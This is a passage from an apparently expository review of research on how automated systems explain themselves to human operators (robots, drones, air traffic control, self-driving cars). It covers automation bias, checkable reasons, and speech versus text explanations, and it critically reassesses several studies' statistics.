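Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object in the question. The software then makes up to four checks, and stops when it finds the mismatch:

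1. Does the robot know this type of object at all? If not, it says so.
2. Can the robot do the action now? If so, the user was mistaken, and it says that the action is possible.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room? If not, it says that it can't find it.
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action? If so, it names the condition, such as having to grasp a bottle before pouring from it. If not, it says that it has not been trained for that action.

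The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the software changes the robot's record. This helps when the robot has misread the scene, because ordinary model reconciliation would only explain the robot's mistaken belief, not correct it. But a mistaken user can also overwrite a correct record, so the robot should look again before acting on the correction.

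Besch and colleagues tested the software on 40 recorded or simulated situations, running each three times. The software correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79 percent of the unmet conditions. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", a kitchen cabinet's product name that the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score to 92 percent. A similar model given only the camera image and the question, without the robot's records, did considerably worse. These scores measure whether the explanation matched the expected answer. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study to test whether the explanations help users understand the robot better.

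People have used MIRIAM, an assistant developed at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. According to *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020), MIRIAM answers typed or spoken questions about drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles, and sends updates and alerts without being asked. In an example from Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), the map shows a vehicle spiralling up but not why. The operator asks, "Why are you spiralling up?" and learns that the vehicle is about to take a GPS fix.

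In an earlier experiment with MIRIAM, participants rated statements about what the vehicles were doing and why, before and after the assistant gave an explanation. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that the explanations "marginally improved" participants' mental models, both of what the vehicles were doing and of how they worked. How these models changed over the experiment differed significantly depending on what the assistant communicated and how. Ratings are a weaker test of a mental model than asking participants to predict a vehicle's next move.

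Contact with underwater vehicles is intermittent, so MIRIAM may also have more than one possible reason for what the operator sees. Hastie and colleagues think the choice between giving only the information that is certain and listing all the options depends on the domain and on how critical safety is. A list gives the operator more to consider, but a single confident guess could create a new false belief.

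Answers to questions can't help an operator in a silent mismatch, who doesn't ask any, so MIRIAM's unprompted updates and alerts matter too.

### Explaining after the mission

A system can correct some false beliefs after the work is over. Military and medical teams hold debriefs to replay what happened and look for the cause of each error. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for such debriefs between a person and an AI agent who build a house together in the video game Minecraft.

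The tool replays what the person and the agent each saw, side by side, on a timeline that marks when the agent made decisions. The person can pause the replay and question OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which answers using a text log of events, a description of how the agent makes decisions, and the time shown on the video. In the researchers' example, the agent keeps chopping wood after the person has enough to finish the house. The person can ask which phase of its decision rules the agent was in, learn why it kept chopping, and plan for that next time.

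There is no evidence yet that this works, because Gu and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. Participants would build three houses, with or without the tool after each one, while the researchers introduced random faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does. The researchers would then test whether participants could tell why the agent had behaved unexpectedly. It is also worth checking whether the tool's answers are true, because Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave clear explanations of robots' logs that were not consistently accurate.

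A debrief suits beliefs about what a system can do, because these carry over from one mission to the next. For example, a review of the flight 214 trainee captain's simulator session could have covered the autothrottle's exception for HOLD at a time when he wasn't busy flying.

Explanations can also be shorter when they are given after the event. In the rescue study, some participants who played the robot left out changes that the commander could infer from the outcome. A commander who has watched the robot pass through a corridor marked as blocked doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

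### How much detail, and when is none better?

The minimally complete explanation contains the fewest facts, but it doesn't determine how much detail to give about each one. "C is too steep" may satisfy one operator, while another wants to know the angle of the slope and the robot's limit. A system can present these details in layers and let the operator choose how much to see.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* applies this to an assistant for air traffic controllers at airports with a single runway. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and gives a written explanation for every change to that order. The layers follow a psychological theory that people think of things more abstractly when they seem more distant in time, space or social terms. Controllers first see a general explanation and can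 select parts of it for more detail. For the robot, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Always shown | "Taking B. A blocked, C too steep" |
| On request | "C has a 24° slope. Robot's limit is 18°" |
| On further request | "Slope measured by laser at 14:02. Limit set for wet ground" |

Nobody has yet shown that the layers correct more false beliefs than a single message does. The top layer is especially important because a busy operator may read nothing else.

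Some operators may not want an explanation at all. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers imagined that an AI system had detected two aircraft on conflicting paths and suggested turning one and changing the other's altitude. They then considered 11 purposes for which they might want an explanation, including these:

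| Purpose or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---:|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Understanding different advice in two similar cases | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| The AI's advice matches the controller's own view | 1, on request |

The controllers tended to want explanations most for tasks they considered least important. They ranked reports and talks with supervisors at the bottom and safety at the top, but the differences in ranking were not statistically significant with only eight people. During live traffic, they preferred short messages they could switch off, or a "Why?" button that shows text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. For reviews afterwards, they wanted more detail, with pictures of the traffic.

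The controllers were divided on whether an explanation would be useful when they disagreed with the system's advice. Some said that it could completely change their decision if it revealed something they had missed. Others said that once they had rejected the advice, they had no use for its reasons and no time to study them. Five of the eight also saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system itself, and one of them thought that a distrustful controller would be sceptical of any explanation.

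Results from earlier projects partly support the reluctant controllers. Fennedy and colleagues describe studies in which controllers preferred a version of the system without explanations. In the European project MAHALO, showing more of the system's reasoning had no overall effect on measures such as acceptance, agreement and workload. Controllers in another project complained that explanations of predicted take-off delays relied on operationally irrelevant factors. These explanations may have failed because they described how the software reached its answer instead of addressing what the controllers misunderstood, but the studies did not test this.

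These interviews show what controllers think they would want, which may differ from what would correct their beliefs. The difference is greatest when the operator and the system agree. After hearing "A is blocked", the robot's operator agrees that B is the best route, but still thinks C is closed. That operator would have no reason to press a "Why?" button, so the robot would have to say "C is too steep" without being asked. Yet most of these controllers said they wouldn't need an explanation when they agreed with the system.

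## Do explanations help operators catch the system's errors?

Suppose the airspace near the power line has reopened early, but the drone is still relying on the old notice. Its operator has heard on the radio that the airspace is open and is about to restore the original route when the message "Avoiding closed airspace until 14:20" appears. The operator decides that the drone must be right. The message would have corrected a mistaken operator if the airspace were still closed, but here it leads the operator to accept the drone's error.

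Overall accuracy can hide this harm. Suppose operators disagree with the drone 100 times, and the drone is right 80 times. If they defer to the drone half the time, whether or not it is right, they make 50 correct decisions and catch 10 of its 20 errors. If a more persuasive message makes them always defer, they make 80 correct decisions but catch none of the errors. Researchers therefore have to plant errors and count how many operators catch.

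### A short reason that operators could check

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, did this in two US Army experiments with a software agent called RoboLeader. In each, 60 people recruited at a university supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader suggested a detour. Each participant received 18 suggestions over three missions, six of them wrong. Map icons marked the possible hazards, and a commander sent messages reporting whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so participants could recognise a wrong suggestion without RoboLeader's help.

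One group of 20 participants saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In the second experiment, which had new participants, the map also showed possible hazards on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were longer and included how it had weighed each hazard.

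| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Good suggestions rejected, of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First: suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| First: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| First: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Second: suggestion only | 1.00 | about 3.8 |
| Second: reason | 0.90 | about 3.8 |
| Second: reason and age of report | 1.50 | about 3.1 |

The approximate figures are calculated from participants' average total scores.

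In the first experiment, participants who saw no reason accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, while those who saw a reason accepted about a fifth. The participants who saw a reason rejected hardly any more good suggestions and decided just as quickly. The reason probably helped because participants could see from it what to check. For example, someone who reads that the detour is due to a possible bomb can look for the commander's latest message about that bomb.

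Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think participants could not tell from a report's age whether it was still true, and deferred to RoboLeader when they were unsure. The power-line drone's display could cause the same problem if it shows only that a notice was issued at 14:08. The operator needs to see that time next to the current list of notices to know whether the notice still applies.

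Choosing a design by its trust ratings would have led to the wrong choice. The group that saw reasons but not the report's age caught the most errors, yet it gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The average was 59 for the group without reasons and 62 for the group that saw both the reasons and the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant. The three groups did about equally well on comprehension questions, so the reasons helped participants catch errors without measurably improving their understanding of the situation.

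In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. Even participants who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, perhaps because the fuller map gave them enough information to judge it. But they also rejected three or four good suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment, and their total scores were no better. The extra information seems to have made people more sceptical of RoboLeader but no better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. This comparison is tentative because the experiments had different participants.

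### A conversation about the evidence

RoboLeader's reasons were easy to check against a commander's message. Results from software that detects cyber-attacks on drones are harder to check because they can depend on many measurements of radio traffic and flight. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether a chatbot would help people examine such results.

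Fifty-seven people with experience of AI or machine learning, in three equal groups, reviewed 20 past alerts. The detector was right about 14 of them and wrong about six. The researchers included high-confidence verdicts that were wrong and low-confidence ones that were right, so participants could not rely on the detector's stated confidence. They recorded one decision before participants used the interface and another afterwards.

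One group saw only the detector's verdict. Another had a dashboard of charts that showed which measurements had led to the verdict, how each measurement generally affected the probability of an attack, and what would have changed the verdict. This group could also alter the measurements and see how the detector responded. The third group got the same analyses from a chatbot, based on the language model Llama 3.1, that answered their questions in prose.

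Participants rated the two explanation interfaces almost equally. The chatbot scored 4.23 for trust, compared with 4.20 for the dashboard, and 3.78 for understanding, compared with 3.68. These were participants' own ratings. They also took a knowledge test, but the paper does not give its results separately. Their decisions differed more:

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
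| Final decision matched the detector's | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Held firm when first right and the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Switched when first wrong and the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final decision right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Relative self-reliance, in the second row, fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard and to 0.11 with the chatbot. Accuracy still rose with both interfaces, but the chatbot group did only slightly better than the 70 percent that someone would have scored by accepting every verdict.

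The averages also give an estimate of how many errors each group caught. If every final decision simply accepted or rejected the detector's verdict, the numbers work out as follows:

| Verdicts accepted | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right verdicts, of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts, of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

On this estimate, accuracy improved only because participants accepted more correct verdicts. Participants with the dashboard caught no more errors than those who had no explanation, and participants with the chatbot caught slightly fewer.

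Self-reliance fell much more sharply than the number of errors caught. The self-reliance measure leaves out people who initially agreed with a wrong verdict but changed their minds after reading the explanation. The explanations may have helped some people in this way, because the chatbot group rejected more wrong verdicts than people who disagreed from the start and held firm can account for. The difference between the two declines could also come from how the researchers averaged the scores.

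The evidence that a chatbot is worse than a dashboard is weak. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups but did not compare the two interfaces directly. With 19 people in each group, the difference between 29 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance. Some of the test statistics also look too large for 57 people. The paper reports 38.26 for self-reliance, but its averages and spreads suggest about 10, which would still be significant. It reports 11.01 for switching to the right verdict, but a value between 1 and 2 is more likely and would not be significant. Treating several scores from the same person as independent could have inflated these values.

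### Why a wrong reason can be convincing

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's coherent prose made the detector's uncertainty less noticeable, though they did not measure this. Fluent explanations still warrant caution because they come from the same system as the verdict and are therefore not a second opinion.

Suppose a detector is right 70 percent of the time. It can give a convincing reason for 90 percent of its right verdicts, but also for 60 percent of its wrong ones. When an operator reads a convincing reason, the probability that the verdict is right becomes:

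(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 78%

The reason should raise the operator's confidence in the verdict only from 70 to 78 percent. If the detector were equally good at justifying right and wrong verdicts, a convincing reason should not change that confidence at all.

Operators also have to decide whether checking is worth the effort. A check pays off when:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

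If one verdict in ten is wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and a missed error wastes an hour, then checking a verdict saves three minutes on average and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. A good explanation makes the check quicker or more likely to find an error. If the explanation is only fluent, it makes an error seem less likely, so the operator stops checking.

Reading the explanation takes attention too. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house in Minecraft with a software robot that fetched materials. Some saw a short phrase describing what the robot was doing, and others saw a diagram of the rules it followed. Novices worked better with explanations, although the diagram could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. In a separate study with 48 people, explanations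 improved situation awareness. An operator can therefore learn from an explanation but lose more by stopping to read it. These experiments did not test whether people caught the robot's errors.

Operators cannot check some reasons from the display. An operator can compare "Avoiding closed airspace until 14:20" with a list of notices, but has to accept or reject "Route risk too high" without checking it.

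An explanation can also misstate the system's reasoning, and checking the decision will not reveal this. When the drone avoids a closure that has ended, its explanation accurately describes reasoning based on a wrong fact. But suppose the drone turns away because its battery is low, and a language model summarising its log reports that it is avoiding closed airspace. If turning away is the right decision, the operator is right to accept it but will wrongly expect the drone to resume the inspection at 14:20. Measures of reliance would count this as a success, but asking the operator to predict what the drone will do next would reveal the false belief.

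A chatbot that puts technical analyses into words adds another place where such a mistake can occur. Nguyen and colleagues describe a test of whether the charts of important measurements reflect how the detector works, but they do not report whether the chatbot's summaries matched the charts.

### Warning operators where the system fails

A designer can tell operators which kinds of cases the system gets wrong instead of explaining each decision. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people recruited online, and included 209 of them in the analysis. Participants identified fake hotel reviews, types of terrain in satellite images, or bird species. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answer, and some also saw a warning when an item belonged to a group that the AI handled badly. The warning could be,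 for example, that the AI was right about only 20 percent of such items.

Each person judged 30 items. The AI's answers were scripted to be correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten in the weak groups. People who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone when judging reviews and birds, but not satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall, on any of the three tasks, than people who had the AI without warnings.

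The warnings clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the groups where the AI performed poorly, two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the species apart fairly well on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers, most of which were wrong. They improved when they were also shown the warning. This is direct evidence that a system can lead people to make errors they would not otherwise make, and that a specific warning can prevent such errors.

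The warnings did not help people catch the AI's errors on the hotel reviews. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, one of the groups where the AI was weak, it was right only 20 percent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, participants could have been right 80 percent of the time on these reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but apparently they did not do this consistently. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do with a warning when they could not judge the review themselves. An operator who gets such a warning also needs to know what to do instead, such as checking another source.

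Trust ratings did not differ between people who saw warnings and those who did not. The warnings also cannot protect operators from errors the developers don't know about.

A general explanation of how a system works is not a substitute for such warnings, because it does not identify which outputs contain mistakes. In the cover-letter experiment, participants who learned how the writing assistant worked wrote letters with more errors, although most participants in both groups noticed that its suggestions contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the better-informed group may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their grammar.

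That group also included fewer native English speakers, 42 percent compared with 67 percent. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group, they could have missed an effect. Knowing how a system works may help more when it helps operators predict when the system will fail. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

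### Three ways to reduce the risk

A designer who wants to keep an explanation but limit over-reliance can show evidence the operator can check, state a known weakness, or ask for the operator's judgement first. On the power-line drone, these might look like this:

| Remedy | What the operator sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | "Closed until 14:20, notice issued 14:08", beside the current list of notices | The operator has to look |
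| Known weakness | "Drone may miss early reopenings. Check current notices" | Covers only failures the developers know about |
| Judgement first | "Keep the original route or detour?", before the drone's choice appears | Takes time and interrupts the operator |

Giving operators evidence they can check is the best-supported approach, based on Wright's first experiment, but Wright's second experiment shows that it may add little when operators already have the facts. The evidence also has to be specific. For example, if a chatbot attributes an alert to unusual radio traffic, it could show the measured rate beside the normal range so the operator can see whether the traffic is unusual.

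Asking operators for a judgement first gives them a chance to think before they get the system's reasons. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study made an initial decision, but those with the chatbot usually abandoned it when they were right and the detector was wrong. The study had no comparison group that skipped the initial decision, so the step may still have helped. Asking operators to record the fact behind their judgement might work better, because they could then check whether the explanation contradicts it. For example, an operator who has written "radio says airspace open" can compare that with the drone's notice.

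Nguyen and colleagues propose making operators pause when the detector's confidence is low. For example, an operator might have to match the chatbot's claim to a trend in a chart before confirming a countermeasure. They have not tested this, and it would not catch confident errors such as those in their own experiment. A system could also require a check whenever a mistake would be serious, however confident the detector is, or for a random sample of decisions.

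Researchers could compare these remedies on the drone's faulty flights. They should record how long each decision takes, because an operator who needs a minute to check a notice may be too late to change the route.

### What EU law says about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

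The requirement does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own safety laws.

Knowing that a system can be wrong may not help operators much in catching its errors. Wright's participants knew that RoboLeader was not completely reliable, but those who saw no reasons for its suggestions still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A provider could teach operators about automation bias, but would still have to test them with planted errors to find out whether they can oversee the system.

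## Does adding speech improve the operator's understanding?

The power-line drone's operator may be watching the camera picture when the message "Avoiding closed airspace until 14:20" appears on the map screen. A voice could give the same reason without making the operator look away. Hearing the reason might help the operator understand the detour better than reading it would, or it might only make the operator more likely to agree with the detour.

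### Free ears and busy eyes

The usual argument for speech comes from the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory. According to the theory, people have partly separate capacities for handling what they see and what they hear, so someone busy with a visual task should take in a spoken message more easily than a written one. Sarter draws on the theory to argue that automated systems should spread their messages across the senses, because cockpit systems rely more and more on displays that pilots have to look at directly.

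The theory predicts that speech helps mainly when the operator's eyes are busy. It gives no reason to expect that people understand a spoken sentence better than a written one once they have taken in both.

Sarter's own evidence concerns touch and peripheral vision. In two simulator studies, instructor pilots had to notice mode changes they had not commanded. They noticed more of these changes when a device vibrated on their wrist or a signal appeared at the edge of their view than when they had only the standard mode display, and they did no worse on their other tasks. Under the heaviest workload, pilots who felt the vibration noticed nearly every change, but those with the peripheral signals still missed many.

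Pilots had to distinguish only two kinds of mode change from the signals, and they confused them in seven of 168 cases by touch and in one of 576 by sight. These results support using a sense that isn't already occupied to get an operator's attention. Neither study tested speech, which, unlike a buzz on the wrist, can be used to explain that the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed.

Speech also has drawbacks that text does not. An operator who misses "14:20" can't look back at it. Operators also have to wait for the voice to reach the return time, which they could skip to in text. At 150 words a minute, a 25-word explanation takes ten seconds. The voice may also drown out a radio call, and operators can't stop hearing it as easily as they can look away from text.

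Switching between senses may also slow people down. Sarter describes an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one, because they could not go back to the sound. They also took longer to begin the interrupting task when it came through a different sense from the one they were using. Other research that Sarter cites found that people detect a signal faster when it comes through the sense they expect, and more slowly when it comes through another. A system that nearly always speaks could therefore make its silent messages easier to miss.

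### A radar task with voice, text or neither

*Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) compared speech with identical written messages. This was the first of the three experiments that led Bogg to doubt SAGAT. The participants were 24 staff and students at Coventry University with no air traffic control experience.

Each participant watched a simplified radar screen on which coloured squares drifted towards the centre. They had to clear each square before it hit another one or reached a central boundary called the deadline. A small square took two seconds to clear and a large one took six. Small squares earned more points, while large ones carried heavier penalties if they got through. Up to five squares were on the screen at once, and participants had to clear about 140 in each ten-minute trial.

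The researchers divided the participants into four groups of six, each working with a different level of automation. The software's messages also differed between the groups, because a more capable system has more to report:

| Level of automation | Who did the work | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The participant chose and cleared each square | Warnings |
| Delegation | The participant chose a square and the software cleared it | Warnings, suggested remedies and acknowledgements |
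| Decision support | The software proposed options, the participant chose, and the software cleared the squares | The same, plus advice on strategy |
| Supervision | The software did everything unless the participant stepped in | Reports of what it was doing and why |

Every participant completed one trial without messages, one with text and one with a synthetic voice, in varying order. The software gave about one message a minute. In the text trials, each message stayed on the screen only as long as the voice would have taken to say it. This made the comparison between text and voice fairer, but it also removed text's main practical advantage, which is that it can stay on the screen.

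Across all four groups, participants cleared an average of 13.25 squares a minute without messages and 13.74 with spoken messages, an improvement of about 4 percent, or five more squares in a ten-minute trial. A separate measure of how fast they worked rose from 56.5 to 57.5. Points did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The results varied by level of automation. Under manual control, people worked faster with the voice than without messages (55.1 compared with 51.9 on the work-rate measure). Text did best under delegation, where it raised squares cleared per minute from 13.4 to 14.5 and average points from 685 to 810. Under decision support, messages changed which squares people chose but did not significantly change performance. Under supervision, participants mostly did not intervene, and messages made no significant difference, though average squares cleared and points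 were slightly lower with them.

The experiment found no significant overall difference in situation awareness (p = 0.419), but the SAGAT scores were so low that the test was unlikely to detect one. Scores on the comprehension questions differed significantly across the three conditions overall (p = 0.031), but no two conditions differed significantly, and the pattern contradicted the researchers' prediction. NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.569).

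Bogg and colleagues treated their prediction about awareness as untested, which is reasonable given these scores. They also suggested that the better performance was indirect evidence of better awareness, but this assumes the link between awareness and performance that the experiment was supposed to examine.

The voice had a much larger effect on how participants felt about the software. Their ratings of it as a teammate averaged 19.0 with the voice, compared with 14.2 with text and 14.6 without messages. Twenty of the 24 preferred the voice. One said it let them hear the software's "thought process".

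### Did the voice itself make the difference?

Bogg and colleagues concluded that both the information in the messages and the mode of communication improved performance. Their main results do not establish the effect of mode. Overall, voice was significantly better than no messages but not significantly better than text, which fell in between. Even if only voice differed significantly from no messages, that would not show that voice was better than text.

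Voice did beat text on one measure of risk. Under manual control, participants left a larger margin with voice, clearing squares an average of 186 pixels from the centre, compared with 169 pixels with text (p = 0.042). But only six people contributed to this result. The researchers also examined nine measures at each of four levels of automation, and one or two of those 36 tests would probably come out significant by chance.

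A more serious problem is that the researchers took one measurement per minute, 240 for each condition, and analysed these as if they came from 240 people. How much this overstates the evidence depends on how consistently the voice helped or hindered the same person from minute to minute, which the paper does not report.

The published p-value for squares cleared with the voice, compared with no messages, is 0.022. By a rough calculation, if each person's minute-by-minute differences had a correlation of only 0.1, the 240 measurements would be equivalent to about 126 independent ones, and the p-value would rise to around 0.15. With a correlation of 0.5, the result would be far from significant. Bogg and colleagues acknowledged that taking ten samples from each person did not make up for having so few people, and they called the experiment a pilot study.

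The teamwork ratings do not have this problem, because each person gave one score per condition. The voice scored clearly higher than both text and silence. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence that speech improved how people felt about the software than that it helped them do the task.

The voice may also have made the software more persuasive. Under decision support, the software sometimes advised participants to go for the most rewarding squares instead of the most urgent ones. Participants followed 53 percent of these riskier suggestions when they read them and 75 percent when they heard them. This difference comes from six people, and the paper reports no statistical test of it.

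Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake, because the software gave it only when every square was well away from the deadline. The researchers did not describe any deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the voice made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. They still warned designers to take care when a voice presents high-risk options, and Bogg later studied whether giving reasons in spoken messages prevents over-reliance.

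### Adding a voice to written explanations

A much larger study did find a very small difference in awareness. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of six scenes, the car did something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw a written explanation, and half of these groups also heard a synthetic voice read it aloud.

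The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest named what the car had detected, such as "Running pedestrian detected". The middle version added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the longest also gave a forecast, such as a 90 percent risk of hitting the pedestrian. The video stopped partway through each scene, and participants answered three SAGAT-style questions, 18 in total.

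People who both heard and read the explanation scored slightly higher than those who only read it (p = 0.040). The voice accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in scores, while the content of the explanation, including whether there was one, accounted for about 25 percent. Scores did not differ significantly among the three explanation lengths, so most of that 25 percent came from having an explanation.

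No group heard the explanation without also seeing the text, so the small gain could have come from the voice or from getting the same message twice. A person who missed a word in one form could catch it in the other. Researchers would need an audio-only group, and ideally another that saw the text twice, to separate these possibilities.

The questions may also have tested memory of the message as much as understanding of the scene. In the published sample question, from a practice scene, the right answer is that the pedestrian intends to cross the street. The middle version of the explanation used almost the same words in another scene. A participant could answer such a question correctly by repeating the message, without being able to predict what the car would do in a new situation.

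The voice had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.789). It increased satisfaction only with the longest explanation, which people preferred to hear as well as read. Avetisyan and colleagues think that hearing and reading a large amount of information makes it easier to handle, while the repetition may be annoying for short messages. Their workload scores can't be used to test this, because the scores for people who heard no voice leave out the question about auditory demand.

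The participants watched clips of 30 to 45 seconds online. Multiple-resource theory predicts that speech would help them because their eyes were on the road scene, but they had no second task competing for their attention. A driver answering email while the car drove might gain more from a voice, or might ignore it.

Avetisyan and colleagues also review earlier driving research. Wang and colleagues found that visual information helped drivers perform more efficiently and auditory information helped them react faster. Seppelt and Lee found that drivers had the most confidence and trust in a system that used both. None of these results shows whether drivers understood more.

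### Voice against text in virtual reality

Avgousti's master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (2025), compared written and spoken explanations. Thirty-six people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated self-driving car. Half read the car's explanations in a line of text that appeared at the top of their view for a few seconds. The other half heard a recorded human voice give the same explanations, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead".

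In the final ten-minute ride, the car met five obstacles or slowdowns. Participants could press one button to make the car more cautious or another to override it. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted it. Avgousti expected the voice to raise trust and reduce unnecessary interventions.

With the voice, trust averaged a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and participants pressed the buttons about one more time on average. Neither difference was significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in trust ran from 0.42 points lower with the voice to 0.88 points higher. For button presses, it ran from about two fewer to four more, against an average of about seven. These ranges include differences large enough to matter, so the study does not show that voice and text are equally good.

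Avgousti's study did not measure understanding either, and the participants' interventions are hard to score as right or wrong. Avgousti scripted the car to handle the obstacles safely, but the car ignored traffic lights and speed limits, so a participant who slowed it down may have had a good reason.

### Better judgement or more agreement?

Speech produced the highest scores in an experiment on judging claims found online. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate the credibility of four claims from 1 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. Everyone outside the control group also received an AI system's verdict and the reasons for it, such as how many web articles supported the claim and how reliable those sources were. They received this as text,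 speech, graphs, graphs with text, or graphs with speech.

| What participants received | Correct ratings |
|---|---:|
| No verdict or explanation | 34% |
| Graphs | 39% |
| Text | 47% |
| Text and graphs | 50% |
| Speech | 56% |
| Speech and graphs | 55% |

Robbemond and colleagues compared each of these percentages with the control group but did not compare speech with text. A rough calculation from their published figures, treating every rating as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between 56 and 47 percent. Combining the groups with and without graphs gives 55 percent for speech and 48 percent for text, with a p-value of about 0.03. Each person gave four ratings, so both p-values are probably too low. Even so, this is a stronger sign of a difference between speech and text than Bogg and colleagues found.

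However, the AI's verdict was always correct, so the experiment could not distinguish judging a statement well from simply agreeing with the AI. The share of correct ratings rose from 35.5 percent on the first statement to 63.2 percent on the fourth. After three examples, participants had probably learned to go along with the AI rather than become much better at judging claims.

The benefit of explanations is also uncertain because the control group got neither the AI's verdict nor its reasons. The other groups could have done better just by copying the verdict. A group that got only the verdict would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

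Multiple-resource theory does not readily explain why speech did best here, because participants had no visual task while they listened. People may skim text but have to let a recording play, so speech might have made them take in more of the explanation. A confident voice may also have been more convincing. Testing both channels with wrong verdicts would help separate these possibilities, since people who had paid closer attention to the evidence should reject more of the wrong verdicts.

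The paper's discussion suggests that speech increased trust and engagement, but its tests found no significant difference in either between the groups. People can apparently follow a system more often without reporting that they trust it more.

An experiment with a busier task gave some support to using both channels. In the experiment, which was run by Cao, Theune and Nijholt and described by Robbemond and colleagues, people played crisis managers after an earthquake and had to tell rescue workers where the victims were. The researchers presented the information as text, images, speech or other sounds, and a combination of text and speech worked best. This shows that a second channel can help people pass on information under pressure, but not that it helps them notice when an automated system is wrong.

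### Positions on the screen, reasons in the voice

The best channel may depend on what the message is about. *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) tested this with 41 licensed drivers who were new to racing. Each drove a simulated racetrack, watched an AI coach drive it, and then drove it again. The coach mainly taught the racing line, the path through the bends that allows the fastest lap.

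One group of ten watched without instructions. A second group heard where the car should go, as in "Move the car to the left edge of the track". A third heard both the positions and the reasons for them, for example that a wider arc preserves momentum. The last group heard the same reasons but saw the positions as a green line on the track. The instructions lasted about eight minutes.

| Instructions | Distance from the racing line, compared with the group without instructions | Top speed, compared with the same group |
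|---|---|---|
| Spoken positions | About 0.3 metres closer | Improved by 9 mph less |
| Spoken positions and reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Visual line and spoken reasons | About 0.3 metres closer | No significant difference |
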